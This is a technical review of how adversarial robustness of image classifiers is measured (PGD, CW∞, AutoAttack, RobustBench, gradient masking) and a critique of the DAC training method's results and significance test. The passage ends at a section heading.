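In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use 50 CIFAR-10 images to show that measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Their example network classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack and 29 under a simple PGD attack. An improved version of PGD reduced this to 27, and a second run with a different objective reduced it to 26. Measured robust accuracy therefore fell from 58% to 52% without any change to the network.

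A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof for each image. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Proofs give little information about large networks trained in the usual way, so researchers rely on attacks.

### The test attacks

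Zhang and colleagues test their networks with PGD-20, PGD-100, CW∞ and AutoAttack. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are the training attack run for more steps. Extra steps help if the attack is still increasing the loss, but they can't make up for a bad starting point or a poor objective. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one network's accuracy was 26.01% under PGD-10, 19.77% under PGD-20 and 17.85% under PGD-50. AutoAttack reduced it to 12.63%.

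The cross-entropy, PGD's usual objective, can also be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the image shows a cat. The logits (2, 1.9, 1.9) give a loss of 1.03, but the network predicts "cat". The logits (1, 1.1, −5) give a loss of 0.75, and the network predicts "dog". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The cross-entropy is not consistent when there are more than two classes.

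The original Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. CW∞, the version for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, usually keeps PGD's updates and replaces the cross-entropy with the margin between the best wrong class and the true one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k\ne y} z_k - z_y$$

This is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so it avoids the problem above. But at each step the attack targets the wrong class with the highest score, which may not be the easiest to reach. If the budget is large enough to make the network classify a cat as a frog but not as a dog, an attack that starts by targeting "dog" can use up all its steps and fail.

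AutoAttack combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists in its account of robustness testing.

| Component | How it searches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy, with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls | Images where the cross-entropy is flat or leads to the wrong peak |
| APGD-T | The same search with a scale-free objective, aimed at one wrong class at a time | Networks with misleading gradients, and classes it does not target |
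| FAB-T | Uses gradients to estimate where the decision boundary is and looks for the smallest change that crosses it | Sharply curved boundaries and misleading gradients |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients | Changes that need a fine, coordinated pattern |

The scale-free objective is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form is

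$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat image with the logits (4, 2, 1), the value is −2/3. For (40, 20, 10) it is also −2/3, because the scale cancels. The targeted form replaces the best wrong class with a chosen one and adjusts the denominator. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, AutoAttack targets all nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-100 it targets only the nine with the highest scores.

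Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after each of the four attacks. The settings are fixed, so researchers can't tune them, deliberately or otherwise, in a way that makes their own method look better. AutoAttack takes much more computing time than PGD-20 because it can need more than 7,500 forward and backward passes through the network for one image, compared with about 40.

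### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers usually measure robust overfitting by the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last. This drop is easy to misread because a method can shrink it by lowering the peak. A network that peaks at 45% and ends at 43% overfits less than one that peaks at 50% and ends at 44%, but its robust accuracy is lower at both checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues choose the best checkpoint using the same test images on which they report results, which makes the peak score slightly too high. If ten checkpoints near the peak were equally robust and each measurement had an independent error of 0.3 points, the highest score would be about 0.5 points too high on average. In practice the errors are partly correlated because the checkpoints are tested on the same images, so the bias is smaller. This fits the 0.2-point difference that Rice and colleagues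 found when they chose the checkpoint using held-out images.

The bias raises the best checkpoint's score but not the last one's, so it also exaggerates robust overfitting. It mostly cancels out in comparisons between methods, although a method with a long, flat peak gets more chances at a lucky score. Choosing the checkpoint with a weak attack can cause a much bigger error.

### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

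Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack, so that the network looks more robust than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports an extreme case. A ResNet-18 was training on CIFAR-10 with single-step adversarial examples at 8/255 when its accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The network still resisted the single-step attack used for training, so the training record did not show the drop.

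Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack had begun to push images in a direction unrelated to the network's real weaknesses.

Accuracy against PGD-3, an attack that takes three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% as the network's robustness collapsed. Anyone who used PGD-3 to pick the best checkpoint would have picked a network with almost no robustness. Zhao and colleagues report a network that, after such a collapse, scored 76.62% against the single-step attack and zero against PGD-10, PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

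DAC trains with ten-step attacks, which makes a total collapse much less likely. But the case shows that clean accuracy and accuracy against a short attack can both rise while robustness falls, so testing with a weak attack may not reveal the loss.

### Logit scale and the cross-entropy

One cause of gradient masking is the size of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

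$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

so the attack pushes the image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to that class's probability. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the predicted label unchanged but alters these proportions.

| Logits for a cat image | Share of the push towards "dog" | Share towards "frog" | Effect on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
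| (400, 200, 100) | – | – | The gradient rounds to zero and the attack stops |
| (4, 2, 1) | 73% | 27% | The attack concentrates on the closer class |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 52% | 48% | The attack splits its effort almost evenly |

In the first row, the probability of "dog" is about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit numbers. A small but nonzero gradient does not weaken the attack, because PGD uses only its sign. Pan describes a related effect, in which a large gap between the logits creates a flat region where short attacks stall but longer ones still reach the decision boundary.

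The last row matters more for DAC, which lowers the variance of the logits. With ten classes and nearly equal logits, PGD pushes the image in nine directions at once. It can reach a loss of 2.3 without changing the label, whereas an image on the boundary between two classes can have a loss of only 0.69. CW∞ and the DLR objective don't have this weakness. Rescaling the logits changes the size of the margin's gradient but not its sign, and leaves the DLR unchanged.

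### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing, an earlier method that also kept logits small, ran into the same problem. It adds a penalty on the squared logits to the training loss. Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that logit squeezing or label smoothing, combined with random noise on the training images, could match or beat adversarial training without using adversarial examples. Robust training would then have required far less computation.

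In 2018, Mosbach and colleagues tested an earlier form of logit squeezing and found that it made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find without making the network truly robust. They also found that the result of a PGD test depended heavily on the attack's settings, so carelessly chosen settings could lead to a false conclusion.

The penalty is closely related to adversarial certainty. For $m$ logits with mean $\bar z$,

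$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k^2 = \mathrm{Var}(z)+\bar z^{\,2}$$

For the logits (4, 1, 1), the left side is 6, the sum of a variance of 2 and a squared mean of 4. The mean doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, so only the variance part of the penalty matters, and DAC lowers that variance. DAC_Reg, a version of DAC that needs less compute, is closer still because it penalizes the variance in the training loss.

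Unlike logit squeezing, which was meant to replace adversarial training, DAC and DAC_Reg add to it and compute the logit variance on adversarial examples. A network trained with either still has to classify PGD-10 examples correctly, which should give it some real robustness. But given logit squeezing's history, a higher PGD score is not sufficient evidence of robustness for any method that lowers logit variance.

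### Adapting the attack to the defence

The general remedy is to design an attack for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences, including the noise-based detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann. Nearly all of the original papers included attacks adapted to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence, using only existing tools.

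Their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. For each defence, they identified the component it relied on most, chose a consistent objective that targeted that component, and tried several ways of optimising it. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient is almost useless. On RobustBench, a network with this defence scores 18.50% under AutoAttack, but one further APGD run and 30 restarts of Square Attack lower this to 7.40%.

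No single attack worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. This limits AutoAttack, which is automatic by design. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples reliably, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger ones.

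DAC gives an attacker less to adapt to because it changes only the training and adds no detector, random noise or extra layer to the finished network. The attacker mainly has to account for the network's low-variance logits by rescaling them, targeting each wrong class separately and restarting the attack many times.

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and replaces the score when someone finds a better attack. Croce and colleagues, who created the benchmark, accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation to classify an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

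In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. For ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, MIMIR Swin-L led the benchmark's list of downloadable models with a robust accuracy of 59.68%. Wang et al. (2024) reported a better result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, beating the ImageNet record at the time by 11.4 points with a very large network that is not on that list.

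MeanSparse, the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry, shows why the benchmark needs adapted attacks. It removes small variations in the internal features of an already trained network. Adding it to the leading network raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. The feature removal is hard to differentiate, so testers replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under this adapted attack, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

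The robust accuracy of a defence based on differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when testers added adversarial examples made against the network it was built on. That network alone has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. In both cases, adding the defence gave no benefit according to the best-known result.

### Criticism of AutoAttack and fixed budgets

Some of the criticism is that the attacks themselves aren't checked. A high score can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and you can't tell which from the score alone. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends AttackBench, which, unlike AutoAttack, measures how close each attack comes to the best result found by any tested attack.

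Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, apply this idea to groups of attacks and also object to testing at one budget. They plot robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Two networks' curves can cross, so the network that is more robust at 8/255 may be less robust at another budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

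They propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve. To estimate the curve, they use attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. They score each attack by how much area it removes, as a percentage of what their full pool of attacks removes. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on all 30 networks. Its weakest scores were under ℓ1 and ℓ2, where it fell below 94% on some networks.

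This is reassuring about AutoAttack for DAC's main experiments, which use ℓ∞. But the measure is relative to known attacks, and most of the 30 networks came from a benchmark that already screens out unusual defences. The objection to single budgets applies more directly to DAC, whose accuracy at test budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 gives three points on such a curve, all measured with PGD.

### DAC on SVHN

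In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, different attacks give the most clearly conflicting results for the WideResNet-34 on SVHN. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint, in per cent.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW∞ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 89.72 | 53.43 | 52.77 | 50.43 | 49.50 |
| DAC | 91.83 | 67.95 | 64.85 | 65.09 | 50.42 |
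| DAC_Reg | 92.13 | 65.96 | 63.68 | 63.87 | 49.95 |

DAC gains 14.5 points against PGD-20 and 14.7 against CW∞, but only 0.9 against AutoAttack. Any successful attack proves a weakness, so the true robust accuracy of DAC's network is at most 50.42%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD-20 therefore overestimates it by at least 17.5 points. The network classified at least 3,800 of the 26,032 test images correctly under CW∞ but incorrectly under AutoAttack.

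The weaker attacks therefore account for nearly all of the apparent gain. DAC doesn't seem to have damaged this network, which is about as robust as the standard one. It may be slightly more robust, but this is uncertain because both AutoAttack scores are upper bounds and the 0.9-point difference is small.

The gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracy shows how unusual this result is. The next table gives this gap in percentage points at the best checkpoint.

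| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | DAC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 3.21 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 3.06 | 4.35 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 4.28 | 5.55 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | 3.27 | 14.43 |

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers with both attacks, and the gap for eleven of them ranged from 2.3 to 6.0 points. DAC's other three gaps fall within that range, but all are slightly wider than under standard training, so DAC may make PGD slightly less effective in general.

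Gradient masking is the most likely explanation for the SVHN result. The drop of 3.1 points between PGD-20 and PGD-100, compared with 0.7 for standard training, suggests that the shorter attack stopped early. But small logits can't be the whole cause, since CW∞ is unaffected by their scale and did no better than PGD-100. The attack may instead have targeted the wrong class or become stuck on an uneven loss surface.

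The training attack may also have contributed. On SVHN it takes ten steps of 1/255, enough to reach the 8/255 limit from the clean image but not to move a pixel from -8/255 to +8/255. A large network could learn to resist this attack without resisting stronger ones. Standard training used the same attack and shows no similar gap, so for this explanation to hold, DAC would have to make the problem worse. The evaluation may also contain an error, although the same pattern appears for DAC and DAC_Reg at both the best and last checkpoints.

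The discrepancy also affects the evidence on robust overfitting. Under AutoAttack, DAC doesn't reduce robust overfitting in this network. Accuracy falls by 8.1 points from the best checkpoint to the last with DAC, compared with 7.8 points with standard training.

Several inexpensive tests could identify the cause:

- **AutoAttack's components.** AutoAttack can report accuracy after each of its four attacks. If APGD-T causes most of the drop, the gradients are usable and CW∞ was probably pursuing the wrong classes. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that the other three missed, the gradients are misleading.
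- **Rescaled logits.** Multiplying the logits by constants between 0.1 and 100 before running PGD changes no prediction. If PGD becomes much more effective at some scale, logit size explains part of its failure.
- **More steps and restarts.** If accuracy keeps falling with 1,000 steps or 50 random starting points, PGD-100 had not come close to the worst case.
- **Borrowed examples.** Researchers could attack the standard network and give the resulting images to DAC's network. If these succeed where PGD on DAC's own gradients failed, they are direct evidence of masking.
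- **A very large budget.** At 128/255, an attack can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no network can do better than always guessing the most common digit. A higher score would mean that the attack itself is failing.

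## Results against standard adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues trained each network with and without DAC for 200 epochs, using PGD-10 as the training attack and a budget of 8/255. They added DAC to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. It fits all three because each makes its training examples from the current weights, and DAC's second update can use the method's usual loss. The gains are generally smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD, but most of them remain. The exception is the WideResNet-34 on SVHN, where most of DAC's apparent gain disappears under AutoAttack.

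The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Network | Training method | Last, without DAC | Last, with DAC | Best, without DAC | Best, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 39.66 | 42.78 | 45.71 | 48.20 |
| PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 44.99 | 46.40 | 48.06 | 48.96 |
| PreActResNet-18 | MART | 44.68 | 47.24 | 46.01 | 47.69 |
| WideResNet-34 | Standard | 45.84 | 49.75 | 51.94 | 53.33 |
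| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 46.53 | 50.50 | 51.31 | 52.42 |
| WideResNet-34 | MART | 44.89 | 47.65 | 48.00 | 49.92 |

DAC improved all twelve scores, by 0.90 to 2.49 points at the best checkpoint and by 1.41 to 3.97 at the last. Even the smallest gain is about three times the usual variation between runs. Testing with PGD overstates some of the gains. For the WideResNet-34 with standard training, DAC adds 2.62 points at the best checkpoint against PGD-20 but only 1.39 against AutoAttack.

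On the smaller network, switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES helps almost as much as adding DAC. TRADES alone reaches 48.06%, 0.14 points below standard adversarial training with DAC. On the WideResNet-34, standard adversarial training with DAC scores about two points higher than TRADES alone.

### Early stopping does more than DAC

DAC's last checkpoint is less robust than the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training, scoring 42.78% against 45.71% on the PreActResNet-18 and 49.75% against 51.94% on the WideResNet-34. Keeping the best checkpoint from standard training therefore gives a more robust network than running DAC to the end, and takes far less computing time. DAC's last checkpoint beats the best one without DAC in only one of the six comparisons, MART on the smaller network.

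DAC also leaves most of the smaller network's robust overfitting in place. Adding it to standard adversarial training reduces the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last from 6.05 points to 5.42. The reduction is larger on the WideResNet-34, from 6.10 points to 3.58.

Zhang and colleagues also tried switching DAC on partway through training, at the points where the learning rate falls. The table shows accuracy against PGD-20 for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

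| DAC starts at epoch | Last checkpoint (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.51 | 49.23 |
| 151 | 45.68 | 49.85 |
| 101 | 45.84 | 50.49 |
| 1 | 45.55 | 52.20 |

The epoch at which DAC starts makes almost no difference to the last checkpoint. Using DAC for the final 50 epochs gives that checkpoint the full benefit and takes about a fifth more computing time than standard training. But the best checkpoint loses more than half of its gain if DAC starts at epoch 101.

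Much of the gain at the peak therefore depends on using DAC in the first 100 epochs, before overfitting begins. Zhang and colleagues consider this a limitation, because it rules out waiting until overfitting appears to add DAC. The need for an early start also suggests that DAC has two effects, raising the peak and reducing the later decline.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on the other two datasets, again in per cent.

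| Dataset and network | Training method | Last, without DAC | Last, with DAC | Best, without DAC | Best, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 39.52 | 40.68 | 46.02 | 48.23 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 45.02 | 46.20 | 48.69 | 50.52 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | MART | 44.54 | 46.18 | 47.38 | 48.50 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 18.52 | 19.09 | 23.45 | 23.95 |
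| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 20.55 | 22.35 | 24.29 | 24.87 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | MART | 21.56 | 22.06 | 23.06 | 24.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | Standard | 22.76 | 23.66 | 25.46 | 27.08 |

Every AutoAttack score rises again, but the gains on CIFAR-100 are small for the PreActResNet-18. With standard adversarial training, its AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint rises by half a point, but its accuracy against PGD-20, PGD-100 and CW∞ falls by 0.03 to 0.18 points, so DAC probably made little difference to this network's peak robustness.

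In four of the seven rows, the drop from the best checkpoint to the last is larger with DAC. It grows from 6.50 to 7.55 points for standard training on SVHN, and from 2.70 to 3.42 for the WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. These networks still finish more robust than without DAC because their peak robustness is higher. But the abstract's claim that DAC mitigates robust overfitting is much better supported on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets.

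### Results under the ℓ2 norm

Zhang and colleagues also trained PreActResNet-18 networks with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 and tested them with PGD-20. DAC improved all six scores. The last column of the table gives Rice and colleagues' results for standard adversarial training with the same budget, using their own settings.

| Dataset | Standard, last (best) | DAC, last (best) | Standard in Rice and colleagues, final (best) |
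|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 63.20 (66.45) | 67.44 (69.11) | 73.6 (74.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.18 (66.02) | 67.37 (69.10) | 68.9 (71.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.68 (39.23) | 36.32 (40.75) | 37.5 (43.2) |

Rice and colleagues' standard networks beat DAC's in every comparison, at both checkpoints. The two baselines should be similar, yet their best results differ by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on SVHN.

Different test attacks might explain part of this, but probably not all. When Wang, Ye and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 on a standard ResNet-18 (under ℓ∞), accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Something in Zhang and colleagues' ℓ2 settings may have lowered their baseline's accuracy, and DAC may have recovered some of that accuracy. Without a stronger baseline or an AutoAttack score, the ℓ2 results add little to the case for DAC.

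### Clean accuracy and the cheaper version

DAC mostly avoids the loss of clean accuracy that often comes with robustness. On CIFAR-10, the PreActResNet-18's clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rises from 82.68% to 83.55% with standard training and from 81.33% to 82.80% with TRADES. But the WideResNet-34's clean accuracy drops from 85.86% to 85.10% at its best checkpoint, and MART's drops from 89.68% to 88.90% at its last checkpoint on SVHN.

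DAC_Reg makes no separate update, so it takes about as long as standard adversarial training. At the best checkpoint on the PreActResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.02%, compared with 45.71% for standard training and 48.20% for DAC, or roughly half of DAC's gain. Its scores with TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10 (48.70% and 47.19%) also fall between those with and without DAC.

It fails badly on the WideResNet-34:

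| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Clean, last (best) | CW∞, last (best) | AutoAttack, last (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.47 (85.86) | 47.85 (54.04) | 45.84 (51.94) |
| DAC | 86.48 (85.10) | 51.51 (54.98) | 49.75 (53.33) |
| DAC_Reg | 85.69 (76.89) | 47.55 (45.98) | 44.24 (44.99) |

DAC_Reg's best checkpoint is almost seven points less robust than the standard network's. Its robustness falls by just 0.75 points from the best checkpoint to the last, but only because the best checkpoint's robustness is so low.

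The clean accuracy of 76.89% suggests that its best checkpoint came early, perhaps before the learning rate first fell. This checkpoint also does worse than the last one against CW∞, so "best" seems to mean most accurate against PGD.

Zhang and colleagues take failures like this as evidence for DAC's separate update. Ordinary gradient steps on a min-max problem can circle around a solution without settling, and an extra step can prevent that. But a poorly chosen penalty weight could also cause the failure. Network size alone doesn't explain it, since DAC_Reg improved the WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 from 25.46% to 26.71% at the best checkpoint.

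### Adding DAC to stronger methods

Standard adversarial training is now a weak baseline, so it matters more whether DAC still helps when added to a better method. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two methods. One is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which is also part of EV-AT. The other is consistency regularisation, which makes two randomly augmented versions of each image, attacks both, and penalises the network if its predictions for them differ.

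The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Without DAC, last (best) | With DAC, last (best) | Gain, last (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard with AWP | 48.75 (49.33) | 49.80 (49.96) | 1.05 (0.63) |
| TRADES with AWP | 49.54 (49.92) | 50.51 (50.63) | 0.97 (0.71) |
| MART with AWP | 46.53 (47.01) | 47.47 (47.73) | 0.94 (0.72) |
| Standard with consistency | 48.08 (48.48) | 49.00 (49.46) | 0.92 (0.98) |
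| TRADES with consistency | 47.75 (47.77) | 48.15 (48.19) | 0.40 (0.42) |
| MART with consistency | 45.53 (45.73) | 48.28 (48.59) | 2.75 (2.86) |

As a single addition to standard training on this network, DAC ranks third, behind AWP and consistency regularisation. Both do better than DAC at the best and last checkpoints. AWP's last checkpoint, at 48.75%, is better than DAC's best, at 48.20%, and only 0.58 points below AWP's own peak.

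DAC still helps when combined with the other two methods, but its gain at the best checkpoint falls from 2.49 points with standard adversarial training to 0.63 with AWP. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to these methods already lowering adversarial certainty indirectly, which leaves less for DAC to reduce. Another possible explanation is that the gains from any two methods that improve robustness may overlap, whatever the mechanism.

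The large gain for MART with consistency regularisation may instead come from DAC correcting a poor combination of methods. Without DAC, the combination peaks at 45.73% under AutoAttack, slightly below MART alone (46.01%). The problem doesn't show up under PGD-100, where the same network scores 56.81%, 11 points higher.

### The significance test

Because most of these gains are small, Zhang and colleagues ran a t-test on them. They took the twelve AutoAttack scores without DAC, which average 47.87%, and the twelve with DAC, which average 48.98%. The test divides the difference between the averages by its estimated standard error:

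$$t = \frac{48.98-47.87}{1.27\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}}} \approx 2.141$$

The 1.27 is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. With 22 degrees of freedom, $t$ must exceed 2.074 to be significant at the 5% level, and it narrowly does.

This is the wrong test for the data for two main reasons. First, it treats the two groups of scores as independent, although each score with DAC can be paired with one without it. TRADES with AWP scores about three points higher than MART with AWP, with or without DAC, and the test treats that difference as noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Second, the last and best checkpoints come from the same training runs, so the twelve pairs contain only about six separate comparisons. Counting them as twelve makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

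A fairer version averages the two checkpoints for each method and tests the six gains directly. They are 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.95, 0.41 and 2.81 points, with a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.85. This gives

$$t = \frac{1.11}{0.85/\sqrt6} \approx 3.2$$

with five degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 2.57. The conclusion survives, and more comfortably than in the original test. The mean is less trustworthy, because MART with consistency regularisation pulls it up. Without that method, the average gain is 0.77 points.

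All six comparisons use the same network and dataset, and three use AWP while the other three use consistency regularisation. The results therefore suggest only that DAC adds a little to these methods in this setting. They don't show whether the extra update works because it lowers certainty.

### No baseline with equal computing time

DAC takes nearly twice as long per epoch as standard adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues don't include a baseline trained for the same amount of time. The extra time could instead be used for more attack steps or a wider network in standard adversarial training. The most informative comparison would keep DAC's second update but replace the first with an ordinary step on the adversarial loss. If the resulting network did as well as DAC, the improvement would be due to the additional step rather than lower certainty.

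The comparison for DAC_Reg is the closest to equal training time, and its results are mixed. You and Lee made a less computationally demanding change, using a quadratic upper bound as the training loss. With ten-step PGD on a WideResNet-34-10, their method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.80% to 51.49%, while training time rose from 24.2 to 26.6 hours. On a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy from 48.33% to 49.91% with 13% more training time. DAC's gain is larger on the ResNet-18 (2.49 points against 1.58) but smaller on the WideResNet (1.39 against 1.69). However, You and Lee's method lowered clean accuracy on the WideResNet by 2.2 points, three times DAC's reduction.

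### Replication and newer methods

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of DAC, although the code is public and the paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Two recent comparisons also leave DAC out. Wang, Ye and colleagues compare their method with 14 others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a module that, like DAC, can be added to standard training, TRADES or MART, and compares it with seven other add-on defences.

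The remaining comparisons are between papers, and these can easily mislead. The best checkpoint of standard adversarial training on an 18-layer network scores 45.71% under AutoAttack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 46.74% in Wang, Ye and colleagues' and 48.33% in You and Lee's. Zhang and colleagues use a PreActResNet-18, the other two papers use the closely related ResNet-18, and the training schedules vary. The spread of 2.6 points is slightly larger than DAC's whole gain, and You and Lee's standard network scores a little higher than Zhang and colleagues' network with DAC.

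The table compares DAC's best checkpoints with scores that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected for the PreActResNet-18. For each competing method, they used the highest score available from earlier papers or their own runs.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 83.55 | 48.20 | 23.95 |
| DAC with TRADES and AWP | 82.85 | 50.63 | – |
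| Weight averaging | 83.50 | 49.89 | 25.83 |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09 | 50.72 | 27.60 |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27 | 50.75 | 27.63 |
| RAAT# (2026) | 82.76 | 51.65 | 28.08 |

Weight averaging is the alternative that most weakens the case for DAC. It trains the network as usual but keeps a running average of the weights, for example by combining 99.9% of the old average with 0.1% of the current weights after each update, and uses the averaged network at the end. This needs almost no extra computation, yet the averaged network is 1.7 points more robust than DAC's, with practically the same clean accuracy. ReBAT already includes weight averaging, and Wang, Ye and colleagues built RAAT#, their method for boundary images, on ReBAT.

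DAC looks better when combined with TRADES and AWP. The combination roughly matches ReBAT and RPAT on CIFAR-10 and has slightly higher clean accuracy, though RAAT# is a point ahead. Zhang and colleagues report no results for DAC with weight averaging, which would be useful to test and would take little extra compute.

Even single-step training now reaches scores in this range. In November 2026, Pan reported 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, averaged over four runs. The method includes a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting, which ruined about half of the runs without it. In that comparison, only standard ten-step training with weight averaging scored higher, and it took several times as much computation. Baseline scores differ between papers here too. Pan reports 50.10% for NuAT, an older single-step method, while You and Lee report 47.70%.

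Other methods do more than DAC to prevent the late decline. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends each epoch's weights with those of the previous epoch. A ResNet-18 trained this way reaches 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 26.09% on CIFAR-100, with almost no gap between the best and final checkpoints.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, which changes the attacker's objective to maximising the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one. The network still minimises the cross-entropy. BETA-AT's robust accuracy doesn't fall late in training, but its best checkpoint is only about as good as those of existing methods. By contrast, DAC raises the peak robust accuracy of the PreActResNet-18 by 2.49 points but leaves nine-tenths of the late decline.

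## Whether overconfidence causes robust overfitting

DAC makes networks more robust, but on the PreActResNet-18 it leaves most of the late decline in place. That is awkward for the idea behind the method. Zhang and colleagues call overconfidence a potential cause of robust overfitting, and their argument has three premises:

1. Late in adversarial training, the network becomes more certain about the adversarial examples it trains on.
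2. This certainty doesn't carry over to test images, so the network copes badly with the less certain examples it meets there.
3. Lowering certainty during training makes the network more robust.

### Certainty on training and test images

The network does become more certain on training images, as shown by the higher logit variance at the last checkpoint than at the best one. But high certainty can't reduce robustness by itself, because rescaling the logits changes certainty without changing any predicted label. If certainty does reduce robustness, it must do so during training, by changing what the network learns.

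Overconfidence could cause robust overfitting through its effect on the gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. An adversarial example with $p_y = 0.99$ gives a gradient of magnitude 0.01, while one with $p_y = 0.3$ gives 0.7, which is seventy times as large. As the network becomes certain about most images, the few it still gets wrong account for a growing share of each update. Zhang and colleagues don't make this argument.

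The evidence that the network's certainty does not carry over to test images is weaker. It comes from the heatmaps, which mostly reflect robust accuracy, while the comparison of logit variance covers only training images. The network might be very certain about adversarial test images but wrong. Measuring the logit variance on those images, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, would settle this.

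### The one-epoch experiment

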